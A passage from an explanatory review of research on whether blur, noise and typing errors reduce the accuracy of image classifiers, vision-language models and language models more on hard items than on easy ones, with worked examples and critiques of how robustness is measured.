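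Sharma and colleagues fitted this model to CIFAR-10 images with defocus blur. Between the mildest and strongest of five blur levels, the number of hard images rose, while discriminability and feasibility fell. The drop in feasibility resembles a data limit, since some images no longer contained enough information for even the best networks. Lower discriminability means that better networks had less of an advantage.

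These changes push the interaction in different directions. If blur only raised every image's difficulty by the same amount, its effect would be additive in logits when γ is the same for all images. Networks that usually answer correctly would then lose more percentage points on hard images. A fall in feasibility lowers accuracy more on easy images. For example, if λ drops from 1 to 0.8 and guessing is negligible, accuracy falls from 95 to 76 percent on an easy image and from 50 to 40 percent on a harder one. Which effect is larger depends on the sizes of the changes.

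The study reports how the mix of easy and hard images changed with blur. It does not report whether blur added more difficulty to images that were hard when clean than to easy ones, which is what the interaction requires.

Its ranking of categories is also difficult to interpret. Sharma and colleagues list frogs and trucks among the categories most affected by defocus blur, and airplanes and horses among the least affected. They calculated each category's robustness from the standard deviation of its scores across severities, and described high values as robust. A high standard deviation normally means that the scores changed a lot, so the ranking may be reversed, unless the paper misdescribes the calculation.

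### Testing difficulty and degradation together

Researchers have rarely tested directly whether noise and blur reduce accuracy more on hard photographs than on easy ones. The studies from 2024 to 2026 mostly compare average accuracy or error patterns, or measure difficulty on clean images. None of the human comparisons described above sorts photographs by an independent measure of difficulty and then degrades them at several levels of severity.

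A test at a single severity could easily mislead. In the invented example below, an easy photograph starts at 3 logits and a hard one at 1, and the three severities subtract 1, 4 and 6 logits from both.

| | Clean | Mild | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy photograph | 95.3% | 88.1% | 26.9% | 4.7% |
| Hard photograph | 73.1% | 50.0% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Extra drop on the hard photograph, in points | | +15.9 | 0 | −18.1 |

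Classifiers lose more points on hard photographs than on easy ones under mild degradation, the same number under moderate degradation, and fewer under heavy degradation. An average over the three severities would show almost no interaction, so a claim that classifiers lose more points on hard photographs needs to state the severity.

This matters even more when comparing people with networks, because the same physical severity affects them so differently. In the 2017 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, people's accuracy fell to about 46 percent when the noise was 0.35 units wide, while the networks fell to about the same accuracy at widths of 0.06 to 0.10. At any one noise level, people might be in the mild column of the table and a network in the heavy one, which alone would make them show opposite interactions. The comparison would be fairer if the noise level were set separately for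 each observer to equalize overall accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues did this when they compared which categories people and networks confuse.

Researchers could test classifiers directly without recruiting anyone, because Mayo and colleagues' ImageNet photographs come from the same validation set that Hendrycks and Dietterich corrupted in 75 ways. They could sort the corrupted photographs by the viewing times of the clean originals. Mayo and colleagues cropped their photographs around the object, so a careful study would apply the corruptions to the cropped versions. A test of people would need new viewers, since someone who has seen the clean photograph may recognise the blurred one from memory.

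A network usually gives the same answer every time it processes the same picture, so its accuracy on one blurred photograph is either 0 or 100 percent. Researchers therefore have to average over many photographs of similar difficulty, several networks or, for noise, many random noise patterns. When the photographs are hard, averaging over many of them is the most difficult of these options, because the standard test sets contain so few.

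Generated images could supply more test pictures. *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?* (2025) describes pictures generated at three levels of difficulty. People judged which of two pictures was harder to recognise, and the resulting ranking correlated closely with the intended levels (0.87). One of the features that varied was occlusion, which is itself a form of degradation because it hides part of the object. Adding noise to those pictures would therefore combine two degradations. A study of noise would do better to vary something like an unusual pose, which makes an object harder to recognise while leaving all of the picture clear.

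## Do vision-language models lose more on hard questions when the image is degraded?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text and answers in text. When researchers blur, shrink or cover the images, these models tend to lose the most accuracy on questions about fine detail, such as small print. They usually lose less on questions that are hard because they need expert knowledge or several steps of reasoning. But most of the evidence comes from comparing whole benchmarks, which differ in much more than difficulty. None of the studies sorted the questions of one task by how hard they were with clean images and then degraded the images.

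Unlike image classifiers, vision-language models can often answer from the wording of the question. Asked how many legs an ostrich has, a model can answer "two" without using the photograph, however blurred it is. A small accuracy drop can therefore mean either that the model copes well with blurred images or that it made little use of the image.

### What the image adds

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, on 197 pairs of pictures, such as a normal ostrich and one edited to have three legs. The model counted correctly on 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the normal count for the edited picture too. But for about half of the wrong answers that gave the normal count, a small trained network could read the true count from an intermediate layer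 of the model, so the model had often registered the edit.

The simplest check is to ask the same questions without the image. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, build two measures on this:

visual gain = clean accuracy − accuracy without the image

relative corruption error = accuracy drop / visual gain

Suppose one model scores 90 percent with the image and 40 percent without it, and another scores 45 percent with the image and 35 percent without it. If blur lowers both models' scores by 10 points, the first loses a fifth of the accuracy it gained from the image, and the second loses all of it.

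Studies need to measure accuracy without the image, because the guessing rate is a poor estimate of it. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models answered 40 to 69 percent of the basic questions correctly with the image and 5 to 9 percent without it. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma4-31B scored 100 percent without images on a five-option task about volume, where guessing would give 20 percent. The layout of that task was fixed, so giving the same answer every time could match the labels.

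### Answers that survive heavy blur

Zhou and colleagues also blurred the images in twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until object outlines disappeared. They counted an answer as unchanged only if it matched the model's answer to the unblurred image at every step, since a model that guesses will sometimes repeat its original answer by luck.

One of the benchmarks, RePOPE, asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph, so guessing gives about 50 percent accuracy. The strongest blur lowered accuracy from 92.7 to 56.8 percent. About half of the answers never changed, and 93.3 percent of those were correct. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the benchmark gives credit for answers that do not depend on the detail blur removes.

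The 93.3 percent accuracy among unchanged answers is weaker evidence than it looks, because those answers were just as accurate on the clean images, whatever kept them from changing. A model that relied on every clean image could produce nearly the same figures as those from RePOPE. Suppose it correctly answers 93 percent of 500 clean questions whose answer is "yes" and 93 percent of 500 whose answer is "no". If it then answers "no" to every blurred image, its accuracy falls to 50 percent, but half of its answers don't change, and 93 percent of those are correct.

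Averaged over the twelve benchmarks, the strongest blur lowered accuracy least for LLaVA-1.6-7B, by 12.4 points, compared with 22.8 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 28.4 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The next table also includes accuracy without the image. It pools all 42,078 questions instead of weighting the benchmarks equally, which makes the drops somewhat larger.

| | Clean | Strongest blur | No image | Drop from blur | Visual gain |
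|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 54.7% | 34.8% | 34.2% | 19.9 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.0% | 37.2% | 34.8% | 27.8 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.1% | 34.1% | 37.8% | 34.0 | 30.3 |

All three models ended close to the accuracy they reach with no image. LLaVA lost the fewest points because it started lowest and the image had added least to its score. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost the most because the image had added most to its score, and it did slightly worse with a heavily blurred image than with none. The twelve benchmarks mix answer formats, so no single guessing rate applies, and the practical floor is the 34 to 38 percent that models score without images. Zhou and colleagues do not break the drops down by question difficulty.

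Models whose scores drop equally can also differ in how they use the image. The Qwen3-VL models feed image features into the language model at its input and again at deeper layers. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) blurred pictures of striped shapes and asked about the direction of the stripes. Blur lowered the scores of the 8-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions by 50 points each. Restoring the sharp features at only the deeper layers raised the larger model's score by 48 points and the smaller one's by 8. If both models had fallen to the guessing rate, their drops would have been equal regardless of their internal differences.

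### Fine detail against expert reasoning

Saxena and colleagues tested nine models on two multiple-choice benchmarks under 133 kinds and strengths of corruption. MMBench mostly asks about what is visible, and the models scored 85 to 91 percent on clean images. MMMU-Pro asks college-level questions with ten options, so guessing gives 10 percent, and the models scored 31 to 42 percent. The most damaging corruption lowered each model's score by 26 to 34 points on MMBench but by only 6 to 15 points on the harder MMMU-Pro.

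The order reverses when the loss is measured as a share of the gain from the image. The image added 44 to 51 points on MMBench but only 7 to 17 on MMMU-Pro. The worst corruption therefore removed about 66 percent of that gain on MMBench, averaged over the nine models, and about 80 percent on MMMU-Pro. This is weak evidence that corruption hurts hard questions more, because picking the worst of 133 results partly selects for chance losses. A chance loss of two points is about 4 percent of the average gain on MMBench and 17 percent on MMMU-Pro.

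The same correction weakens a claim about colour. Saxena and colleagues infer that perception depends on absolute colours and reasoning does not, because inverting the images' colours lowered scores by 10.1 points on MMBench and 1.4 on MMMU-Pro. The losses are about 22 and 12 percent of the average visual gain, which reduces the difference from sevenfold to about twofold.

*Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xing, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on images degraded by noise, motion blur, defocus blur, snow and fog. Some scores rose when the images got worse, which is the paradox in the title. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under defocus blur.

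| | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LLaVA-1.6-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (reading text in photographs) | 77.9 to 54.2 | 63.8 to 51.5 | 58.2 to 54.1 |
| MathVista (mathematics with figures) | 61.6 to 56.5 | 26.5 to 25.7 | 23.3 to 24.4 |
| MMMU (college-level questions) | 43.7 to 39.7 | 34.2 to 34.2 | 28.7 to 29.5 |
| ScienceQA (science questions with images) | 79.3 to 75.7 | 71.3 to 72.1 | 64.9 to 65.2 |

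In every model, accuracy fell most on reading text, although this was far from the hardest task by clean accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost 24 points on TextVQA and 4 on MMMU, where its clean score was much lower. Part of this contrast comes from the answer format. TextVQA requires free-form answers, which a model can rarely guess, while ScienceQA is multiple choice, so a model can sometimes guess correctly even when the image is too degraded to use.

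The gains from degradation were mostly small and appeared only in the two LLaVA models, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B never beat its clean score on any task. The largest gain was on MathVista, where fog raised LLaVA-1.6's score from 26.5 to 30.7 percent. LLaVA-1.5 gained 1.1 points there on average over the five degradations. Xing and colleagues found that degradation concentrated LLaVA-1.5's attention on fewer regions of the image, and suggest that this may help it focus on what matters. Another possible explanation is that a model that gets three quarters of the questions wrong has few correct answers to lose and many wrong ones that a random change might fix.

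Another weakness of comparing benchmarks is that models rely on the image more in some tasks than in others. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) gave six models an image and a text that supported different answers, then made one of them harder to read. With images of arithmetic problems, five of the six models shifted more strongly away from degraded text than from degraded images. With charts, all six shifted more strongly away from degraded images. A gap between an arithmetic benchmark and a chart benchmark could therefore reflect this difference in reliance as easily as a difference in difficulty.

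The choice of metric can also make comparisons between models misleading. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, degraded the images in multiple-choice chemistry and mathematics questions and report that high clean accuracy does not reliably predict robustness. Their index includes the share of clean accuracy that a model loses. Suppose each question has four options, and corruption takes one model from 90 to 45 percent and another from 35 to 25. The first loses half of its accuracy and the second 29 percent, so the second looks more robust even though it now scores no better than chance. Rehman and Shafique also compare whole sets of questions, not easy and hard questions within a set.

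### Testing only the questions that models get right

Some studies use only questions that a model answers correctly on clean images. This guarantees room for accuracy to fall, but it also removes most of the hard questions and reintroduces the regression to the mean described earlier.

Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared SmolVLM2, which has 500 million parameters, with a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B compressed to 4-bit numbers. The test applied a fairly mild blur to 100 images on which both models had been right. Each model then got three wrong, and these were different images for each model. The plausible range for each drop is 0 to 7 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The models answered in free text, which makes lucky guesses rare, but the scoring accepted a caption that shared a single content word with the reference.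 Erol notes that the selection may favour visually simple images. Both models had been right on only 38 percent of the questions from VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs.

Erol also ran the uncompressed Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these images. It scored 97 percent with and without blur, which he takes as a sign that compression makes the model more sensitive to blur. But the way the images were chosen could produce the same result, because the compressed model had to be right on every clean image and the uncompressed one did not.

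*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that more severe corruption did more damage to answers that had been correct, while some answers that had been wrong moved towards the correct option. The paper treats this movement as instability, not real improvement, and regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. This result gives no reason to think that blur helps with hard questions.

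Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, followed medical images through 15 levels of noise or blur, from 0 (clean) to 14 (completely black). They started with three models and three datasets, but only MedGemma, a medical model, gave enough confident and correct answers on clean images. They set the floor at the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer in the sample, which was 50 percent for yes-or-no questions about radiology images, 25 percent for grading eye disease and 18.5 percent for naming skin lesions.

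Under noise, MedGemma's share of confident correct answers reached this floor at level 3 for skin lesions, level 4 for eye disease and level 8 for radiology. The radiology answers seem the most robust, even though their floor is the highest, but 37 of the 128 radiology questions stayed correct at every level, including the black image, and the correct answer to 34 of those was "no". With a black image, MedGemma answered "no" to 81 questions and "yes" to 32, and declined to answer the rest. This default depended on the order of the options. On 120 clean radiology images, it answered "no" 66 percent of the time with the options in the original order and "yes" 78 percent of the time with the order reversed.

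This apparent robustness probably comes partly from testing only questions that MedGemma had already answered confidently and correctly. Hao and Floresca measured how much the wording of each question, without any image, raised the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Among the radiology questions, the increase was clearly larger for those it had answered confidently and correctly, so choosing them also favoured questions that need the image less. The experiment also left out most of the hard questions within each dataset, and difficulty varied only between the three datasets.

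### Can models predict their own losses?

A model that could predict how much accuracy it loses on degraded images could request a sharper image or pass the question to a stronger system. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested this ability in 27 open models and 6 proprietary ones. They showed each model three example questions at one level of degradation, asked what percentage of 100 similar questions it would answer correctly, and then measured its actual accuracy. For comparison, they also predicted each model's drop from the average drop of the other open models.

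Four of the tasks were reading text, finding small objects in large images, recognising attributes such as colour, and reading values from charts. For these, Kim and Moon lowered the resolution in steps, down to 1/32 along each side, and separately added blur, noise, compression artefacts or grey rectangles that hid part of the image. For a fifth task, counting, they left the photographs clean and raised the number of objects from 1–3 to 21–50.

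The models overestimated some losses and underestimated others. Under blur, 23 of the 25 open models tested predicted too large a drop, often down to zero, while real accuracy on multiple-choice questions stopped falling at the guessing rate. On counting, every open model predicted too small a drop, and 22 of 27 gave nearly the same prediction for 21–50 objects as for 1–3. In every condition, nearly every model's prediction was less accurate than the average drop of the other models. Across blur, noise, compression and occlusion, GPT-6.1 Terra's predictions were only 2 points further from the truth than that average and Claude Sonnet 5.5's only 3, compared with 15 for a typical open model.

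In these studies, the number of objects to be counted is the clearest example of difficulty that varies within one task. But Kim and Moon did not also blur the counting photographs, so their results cannot show whether blur and difficulty interact. Blurring the photographs at each number of objects would test this.

Their resolution results do show how a floor effect makes strong models lose more points. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 started about 20 points above the open models on full-size images and fell to the same level at the lowest resolution. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also lost more points in the blur experiment because it started higher.

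The confidence a model shows while answering is a better signal of its losses at low resolution than the losses it predicts in words. Kim and Moon averaged the probability that a model assigned to its own answers, without telling it whether they were right. After they controlled for the other models' results, this average still correlated with the model's own losses (0.23). The losses that models had predicted in words correlated more weakly (0.13), and that correlation could be zero.

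They also tested how useful the predictions are in practice by having models choose the lowest-quality image that would keep the loss within a set limit. The open models' choices were on average 1.6 quality levels from the best one, compared with 0.8 for choices based on the other models' average losses. Training three of the models on their own past accuracy reduced their error from 1.7 levels to 1.0, but using the other models' average still gave a smaller error, 0.7.

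## Do typing errors hurt language models more on hard problems?

Typing errors lower language models' accuracy on most tasks, often by more points on arithmetic word problems than on yes/no questions. Several research groups conclude that typing errors do more damage when a problem takes many steps of reasoning. The evidence is weak because the tasks differ in much more than difficulty. When one group put the same kind of spelling mistakes into easier and harder mathematics problems, the models' accuracy fell more on the easier ones.

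### How a typing error changes the tokens

A language model receives text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits the text, and the model looks up a learned list of numbers for each token. Common words usually have their own token. Zhu and colleagues give the example of typing "reason" but hitting P instead of O. The result, "reaspn", is unlikely to be in any vocabulary, so the tokenizer builds it from fragments such as "re", "asp" and "n" (the exact split varies by model). The entries for these fragments have little to do with reasons, so the model has to infer the intended word from the context.

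A single wrong letter can replace a whole token, whereas blur on a picture of text removes detail gradually. In one experiment in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025), accuracy was only 3.2 percent when researchers inserted one letter A at a time, lower than when they inserted two. The tokenizer often merged the single A with its neighbours into a misleading token. When the researchers forced the tokenizer to treat every character separately, the anomaly disappeared.

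The early paper *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (2024) selected the typing errors that most harmed Mistral-7B's performance and found that they also lowered the accuracy of larger models. Most of the studies below place errors at random, which is closer to ordinary typing.

### Grade-school mathematics and language inference

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models with a program that imitates human typists. The program puts more errors in long words, leaves the first letter unchanged, and swaps two letters only if different hands type them. English readers judged 10 of 15 sentences from this program to be natural, compared with about 5 of 15 when the errors ignored the keyboard layout.

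On MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems in several languages, the average score of the Qwen models fell from about 40 to about 27 percent when there were seven typing errors per ten words. This drop is about 0.6 logits, the same as a fall from 65 to 50 percent. On XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, their score barely changed with one error per ten words. Zhao and colleagues suggest that typing errors disrupt multi-step reasoning more than classification, but this compares heavy degradation on one task with light degradation on the other.

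Gemma-3-4B allows a fairer comparison because it was evaluated on both tests at the same error rates, with errors from three sources. The table shows how its scores changed between one and seven errors per ten words. Guessing gets a third of the XNLI answers right, so the XNLI losses in logits are calculated after removing correct guesses.

| Source of errors | XNLI | MGSM | XNLI loss in logits | MGSM loss in logits |
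|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated typing | 55.8% to 43.2% | 53.8% to 38.8% | 1.08 | 0.61 |
| Wikipedia edit history | 57.7% to 38.8% | 53.3% to 16.4% | 1.86 | 1.76 |
| Random letters | 56.3% to 40.7% | 46.9% to 12.0% | 1.44 | 1.87 |

Mathematics lost more percentage points than language inference in every row. In logits, imitated typing errors hurt language inference more, Wikipedia errors hurt both about equally, and random errors hurt mathematics more. These figures assume, perhaps wrongly, that a model guesses evenly among the three options when it doesn't know the answer. Some Wikipedia edits also replace a word with one of a different meaning, which can change the question.

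Questions are also harder for a model in a language it handles less well, so the study's results can be compared across languages. With one error per ten words, the Gemma models lost 5.0 points in Bengali and gained 1.1 in English, where their clean score was higher. But they lost the most, 6.8 points, in Russian, where their clean score was highest. The mix of tasks differs somewhat between languages, but these results do not suggest that a low clean score predicts a large loss.

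### Four tasks and three kinds of noise

Zhu and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 questions sampled from each of four benchmarks. Besides GSM8K and BoolQ, they used PIQA, which asks which of two ways of doing an everyday task would work, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible of four continuations of a text. The errors they added were neighbouring-key typos, swaps of two adjacent letters, and filler such as "um". The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models.

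| | Guessing | Clean | Wrong keys in 10% of words | Swaps in 10% of words | Wrong keys in 30% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 50% | 85.9% | 76.7% | 78.7% | 56.4% |
| PIQA | 50% | 79.7% | 63.3% | 63.4% | 48.9% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 61.6% | 48.0% | 46.7% | 29.5% |
| GSM8K | about 0% | 68.6% | 55.7% | 44.4% | 19.1% |

Filler changed the average accuracy on each task by less than one point, so a slightly longer question does not explain the losses.

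Zhu and colleagues conclude that multi-step reasoning is the most vulnerable, because accuracy fell most steeply on GSM8K as the errors increased. With wrong keys in 30 percent of the words, accuracy fell 49.5 points on GSM8K and 29.5 on BoolQ. But BoolQ accuracy could not have fallen much further, because by then the models were close to guessing on all three multiple-choice tasks. They had lost 82 percent of their margin above guessing on BoolQ and all of it on PIQA, compared with 72 percent on GSM8K.

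GSM8K wasn't the hardest task for these models either. After correcting for lucky guesses, their accuracy was about 72 percent on BoolQ, 69 percent on GSM8K, 59 percent on PIQA and 49 percent on HellaSwag. If difficulty determined how much damage typing errors do, accuracy should have dropped most on HellaSwag.

Letter swaps in 10 percent of the words lowered scores by 24 points on GSM8K and by 16 on PIQA, the next most affected benchmark. A likely reason for the larger drop on GSM8K is that the swaps could alter numbers. Among GSM8K problems that the models solved without typing errors, 77 percent of the answers became wrong when a swap hit a numeral, compared with 33 percent when it didn't. A swap inside a numeral can change the correct answer, so some of these failures are not due to degradation as defined earlier. Zhao and colleagues protected numbers from errors, which may be one reason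 why their imitated typing errors lowered mathematics scores less than random ones did.

### Attention diversion

Zhu and colleagues propose that typing errors hurt language models by diverting their attention. Attention is the set of weights that control how much a model draws on each of the other tokens when it processes a given token. In one GSM8K example, typing errors broke words into fragments, which lengthened the question from 48 to 63 tokens and received 67 percent of the attention. The model answered 4 instead of 14.

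One of several tests padded 500 GSM8K questions with neutral words until they had as many tokens as the misspelled versions, to separate the effect of splitting from that of length. Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.4 percent on the clean questions, 66.2 with padding, 64.2 with wrong keys and 68.2 with swaps. This is weak support, since padding did more harm than swaps. Swaps lowered the model's score by only about 1 point here, compared with 28 points at the same error rate in the main experiment. Its loss from wrong keys ranged from 5 to 38 points across the paper's GSM8K experiments, which used different questions and, in some cases, different prompts. This range is wider than most of the gaps between tasks.

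They also ran 100 misspelled GSM8K questions through each model and replaced parts of its processing with the same parts from a run on the correctly spelled questions. Restoring only the clean attention made accuracy worse in three of the four models, because the model then attended closely to the wrong tokens. Restoring only the clean tokens clearly helped one model. Restoring both recovered 45 to 71 percent of the lost accuracy in three models. This is unsurprising, because it gives the model most of the clean question back.

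Attention diversion might explain why typing errors do harm, but not why they do more harm on some tasks. Llama-3.1-8B gave the fragments less attention on GSM8K than on BoolQ, yet lost more accuracy on GSM8K. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on whether the model can recover the damaged information from the rest of the question. They tested this by adding irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems. Errors in the sentences needed for the answer lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, compared with 2.5 points for errors in equally long irrelevant sentences. Whether information can be recovered is separate from difficulty, since an easy problem can also depend on a number that appears only once.

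The same property makes the damage hard to repair. Spell-checking recovered 30 percent of the accuracy lost to wrong-key errors on BoolQ, but it made results worse after swaps because it replaced some misspelled words with the wrong real words. When Llama-3.1-8B rewrote the questions before answering, its BoolQ score fell from 73 to 13 percent.

### Does more reasoning help?

A model that reasons for longer might notice and correct typing errors, or it might carry an early misreading through more steps. Zhu and colleagues tested this by running GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, with its thinking mode on and off. The table shows how many points the model lost when 10 percent of the words contained wrong-key errors.

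| | BoolQ | PIQA | HellaSwag | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 11 | 16 | 6 | 4 | 9.3 |
| Thinking on | 19 | 8 | 23 | 9 | 14.7 |

The average loss was about 1.6 times as large with thinking on, although clean accuracy was almost the same. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage. But this test used only 100 questions per task, and most of the gap comes from HellaSwag, which asks for a plausible continuation and needs little multi-step reasoning. Without HellaSwag, the average loss is 12.0 points with thinking on and 10.3 with it off. Even with HellaSwag included, the 5.4-point gap could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 3.5 points if the answers are independent. Swaps gave a smaller gap in the same direction, with losses of 8.7 points with thinking on and 5.0 with it off.

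A test with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, made the same GSM8K problems easier by letting the model work step by step. When it had to answer directly, it solved 42 percent of the clean problems and 40 percent of those with swaps. When it could work step by step, it solved 90 and 70 percent. The loss was much larger in the easier condition, probably because a misread word makes little difference on a problem the model cannot solve anyway.

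*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The tests covered customer-service, everyday and search tasks. The noise included vague or contradictory requests from users and tools that failed or returned incomplete or wrong results, but not typing errors. A language model generated the noise from instructions that the researchers had tuned to do as much damage as possible while keeping each task solvable. The models lost 20.8 percent of their clean scores on average, and noise from tools did more damage than noise from users.

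Wang and colleagues report that reasoning ability and robustness "are not closely related" and that thinking models were less robust in most settings. They suggest that thinking models treat noise as a meaningful signal and reason from it. Their published scores make the comparison between modes less clear. Of the eight models with both a thinking and a non-thinking version, six lost a smaller share of their score to tool noise in the thinking version on τ²-bench, the customer-service test. GLM-4.6, for example, fell from 74 to 48 percent without thinking and from 75 to 56 percent with it. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that good reasoning does not protect agents from noise, and weaker evidence that reasoning makes them more vulnerable to it.

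### Easier and harder mathematics

Comparing two sets of mathematics problems removes some differences between tasks, since both require exact answers that are hard to guess. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on GSM8K, MATH (a set of high-school competition problems) and two other sets. One kind of noise replaced words with misspellings that people had made on Wikipedia. The table shows single-answer accuracy without and with these misspellings for five of the models.

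| | GSM8K | MATH | GSM8K loss in logits | MATH loss in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.8% to 26.4% | 6.8% to 4.2% | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2% to 46.6% | 23.3% to 18.5% | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9% to 57.3% | 52.4% to 41.0% | 1.22 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.5% to 75.0% | 52.2% to 44.4% | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 91.1% to 74.0% | 60.4% to 55.3% | 1.28 | 0.21 |

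Every model lost more accuracy on the easier problems, in both percentage points and logits. Alavi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that difficulty amplifies the harm, since a larger share of originally correct answers became wrong on MATH, the harder set. This measure is subject to the regression to the mean described earlier, because the models give varying answers to the same question. Qwen3-4B's answers varied a lot on MATH, where a majority vote over 25 attempts raised its clean accuracy from 52 to 73 percent.

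The table does not prove that hard problems are more robust, because the MATH problems probably received fewer errors. They contain many formulas, which a dictionary of misspelled words leaves unchanged. The Wikipedia misspellings can also change a sentence more than a slip of the finger would. In one GSM8K problem, "She eats three for breakfast" became "The eats three por breakfast". The model's solution had the ducks eating the eggs, left out the four that went into muffins, and gave 26 instead of 18.

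Results for other kinds of noise are less consistent. Extra punctuation hurt some of these models more on GSM8K and others more on MATH. *ArithmAttack* (2025) also added punctuation to GSM8K, and five of its eight models lost fewer than 8 points even at the highest noise level. Zhu and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on 100 problems from each set. Swaps lowered its accuracy from 92 to 79 percent on GSM8K and from 68 to 60 percent on MATH algebra, while wrong keys lowered it by 1 point on GSM8K and 6 on MATH. With only 100 problems per set, these differences are too small to show which set is more vulnerable.

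Losses aren't larger on harder multiple-choice exams either. In *LANTERN*, Gemma-2-2B scored slightly higher with typing errors in its input than without them on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. As with GPQA, though, a small model may be close to guessing on that exam.

### Reading errors and step errors

A small chance of error at each step adds up quickly as the number of steps grows (*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, 2025), so typing errors could plausibly hurt more on long problems. Suppose they lower the chance of getting each step right from 99 to 97 percent. Accuracy then falls from 98 to 94 percent on a two-step problem and from 92 to 78 percent on an eight-step one. The two-step problem keeps 96 percent of its original accuracy, while the eight-step problem keeps 85 percent.

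But the typing errors are only in the question, so they might cause a single misreading at the start. If the model misreads one question in ten and then always fails, accuracy falls from 98 to 88 percent on the short problem and from 92 to 83 percent on the long one, which is 90 percent of the original accuracy in both cases.

These two accounts make different predictions about the share of its accuracy a model keeps. In the study by Alavi and colleagues, Mistral-7B kept 62 percent of its accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH, and Qwen3-14B kept 86 percent on GSM8K and 85 percent on MATH. The other three models kept a larger share on MATH. These results fit a single misreading better than damage at every step, although MATH had fewer misspelled words, which could have hidden some damage.

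Varying difficulty within one benchmark would be a better test. Every MATH problem has a difficulty level from 1 to 5, but none of these studies reports the effect of typing errors at each level. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) uses only level 5 problems and changes the mathematics itself, so the answers change too. *MATHRobust-LV* (2025) rewords 130 problems, all from levels 4 and 5. Zhao and colleagues added typing errors to problems from AIME, a difficult competition, and accuracy generally fell as the errors increased. They suggest that typing errors may reduce accuracy even more on harder problems, but they had only 60 problems per language, so a single problem changed accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

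A direct test would put the same number of typing errors into problems from all five difficulty levels of MATH, changing only ordinary words and leaving numbers and formulas intact. The choice of model would matter, because *MATH-Perturb* notes that the strongest models solved over 90 percent of MATH by early 2025, which puts them close to a perfect score on the easier levels.

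## How should robustness be reported when items differ in difficulty?

A robustness score for a whole test depends on the test's mix of easy and hard items as well as on how much degradation hurts the model's performance. Researchers can separate the two if they determine each item's difficulty in advance, test the model on clean and degraded versions of the same items, and report the results at each level of difficulty. Few studies of noise, blur or typing errors do this.

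### One loss on two tests

In the earlier logistic example, degradation lowers the logit of every easy and medium item by 1.5. Accuracy falls from 95.3 to 81.8 percent on the easy items (clean logit 3) and from 50 to 18.2 percent on the medium ones (clean logit 0). One test has 90 percent easy and 10 percent medium items, and another has equal numbers of each.

| | Mostly easy test | Evenly split test |
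|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90.7% | 72.6% |
| Degraded accuracy | 75.4% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy drop | 15.3 points | 22.6 points |
| Share of accuracy kept | 83% | 69% |
| Errors multiply by | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Drop in the logit of average accuracy | 1.16 | 0.98 |

The model and the damage are the same in both columns, but accuracy falls by 15 points on the mostly easy test and 23 points on the evenly split test. The model looks more robust on the mostly easy test when measured by the accuracy drop or the share of accuracy kept, but more robust on the evenly split test when measured by the growth in errors.

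The last row shows that converting the average scores to logits doesn't recover the true loss of 1.5. The average combines items on the steep part of the logistic curve with items on the flat part, so its logit changes less than any single item's. The conversion works only within a group of similar items. Within each group, both tests give the same drops, 13.5 points on easy items and 31.8 on medium ones.

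Two tests can also have the same clean accuracy and respond very differently to degradation. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 22 language models to three benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, a set of these models averaged roughly 83 percent both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Performance varied more from question to question on the word problems, while repeated answers to the same question varied more on the arguments.

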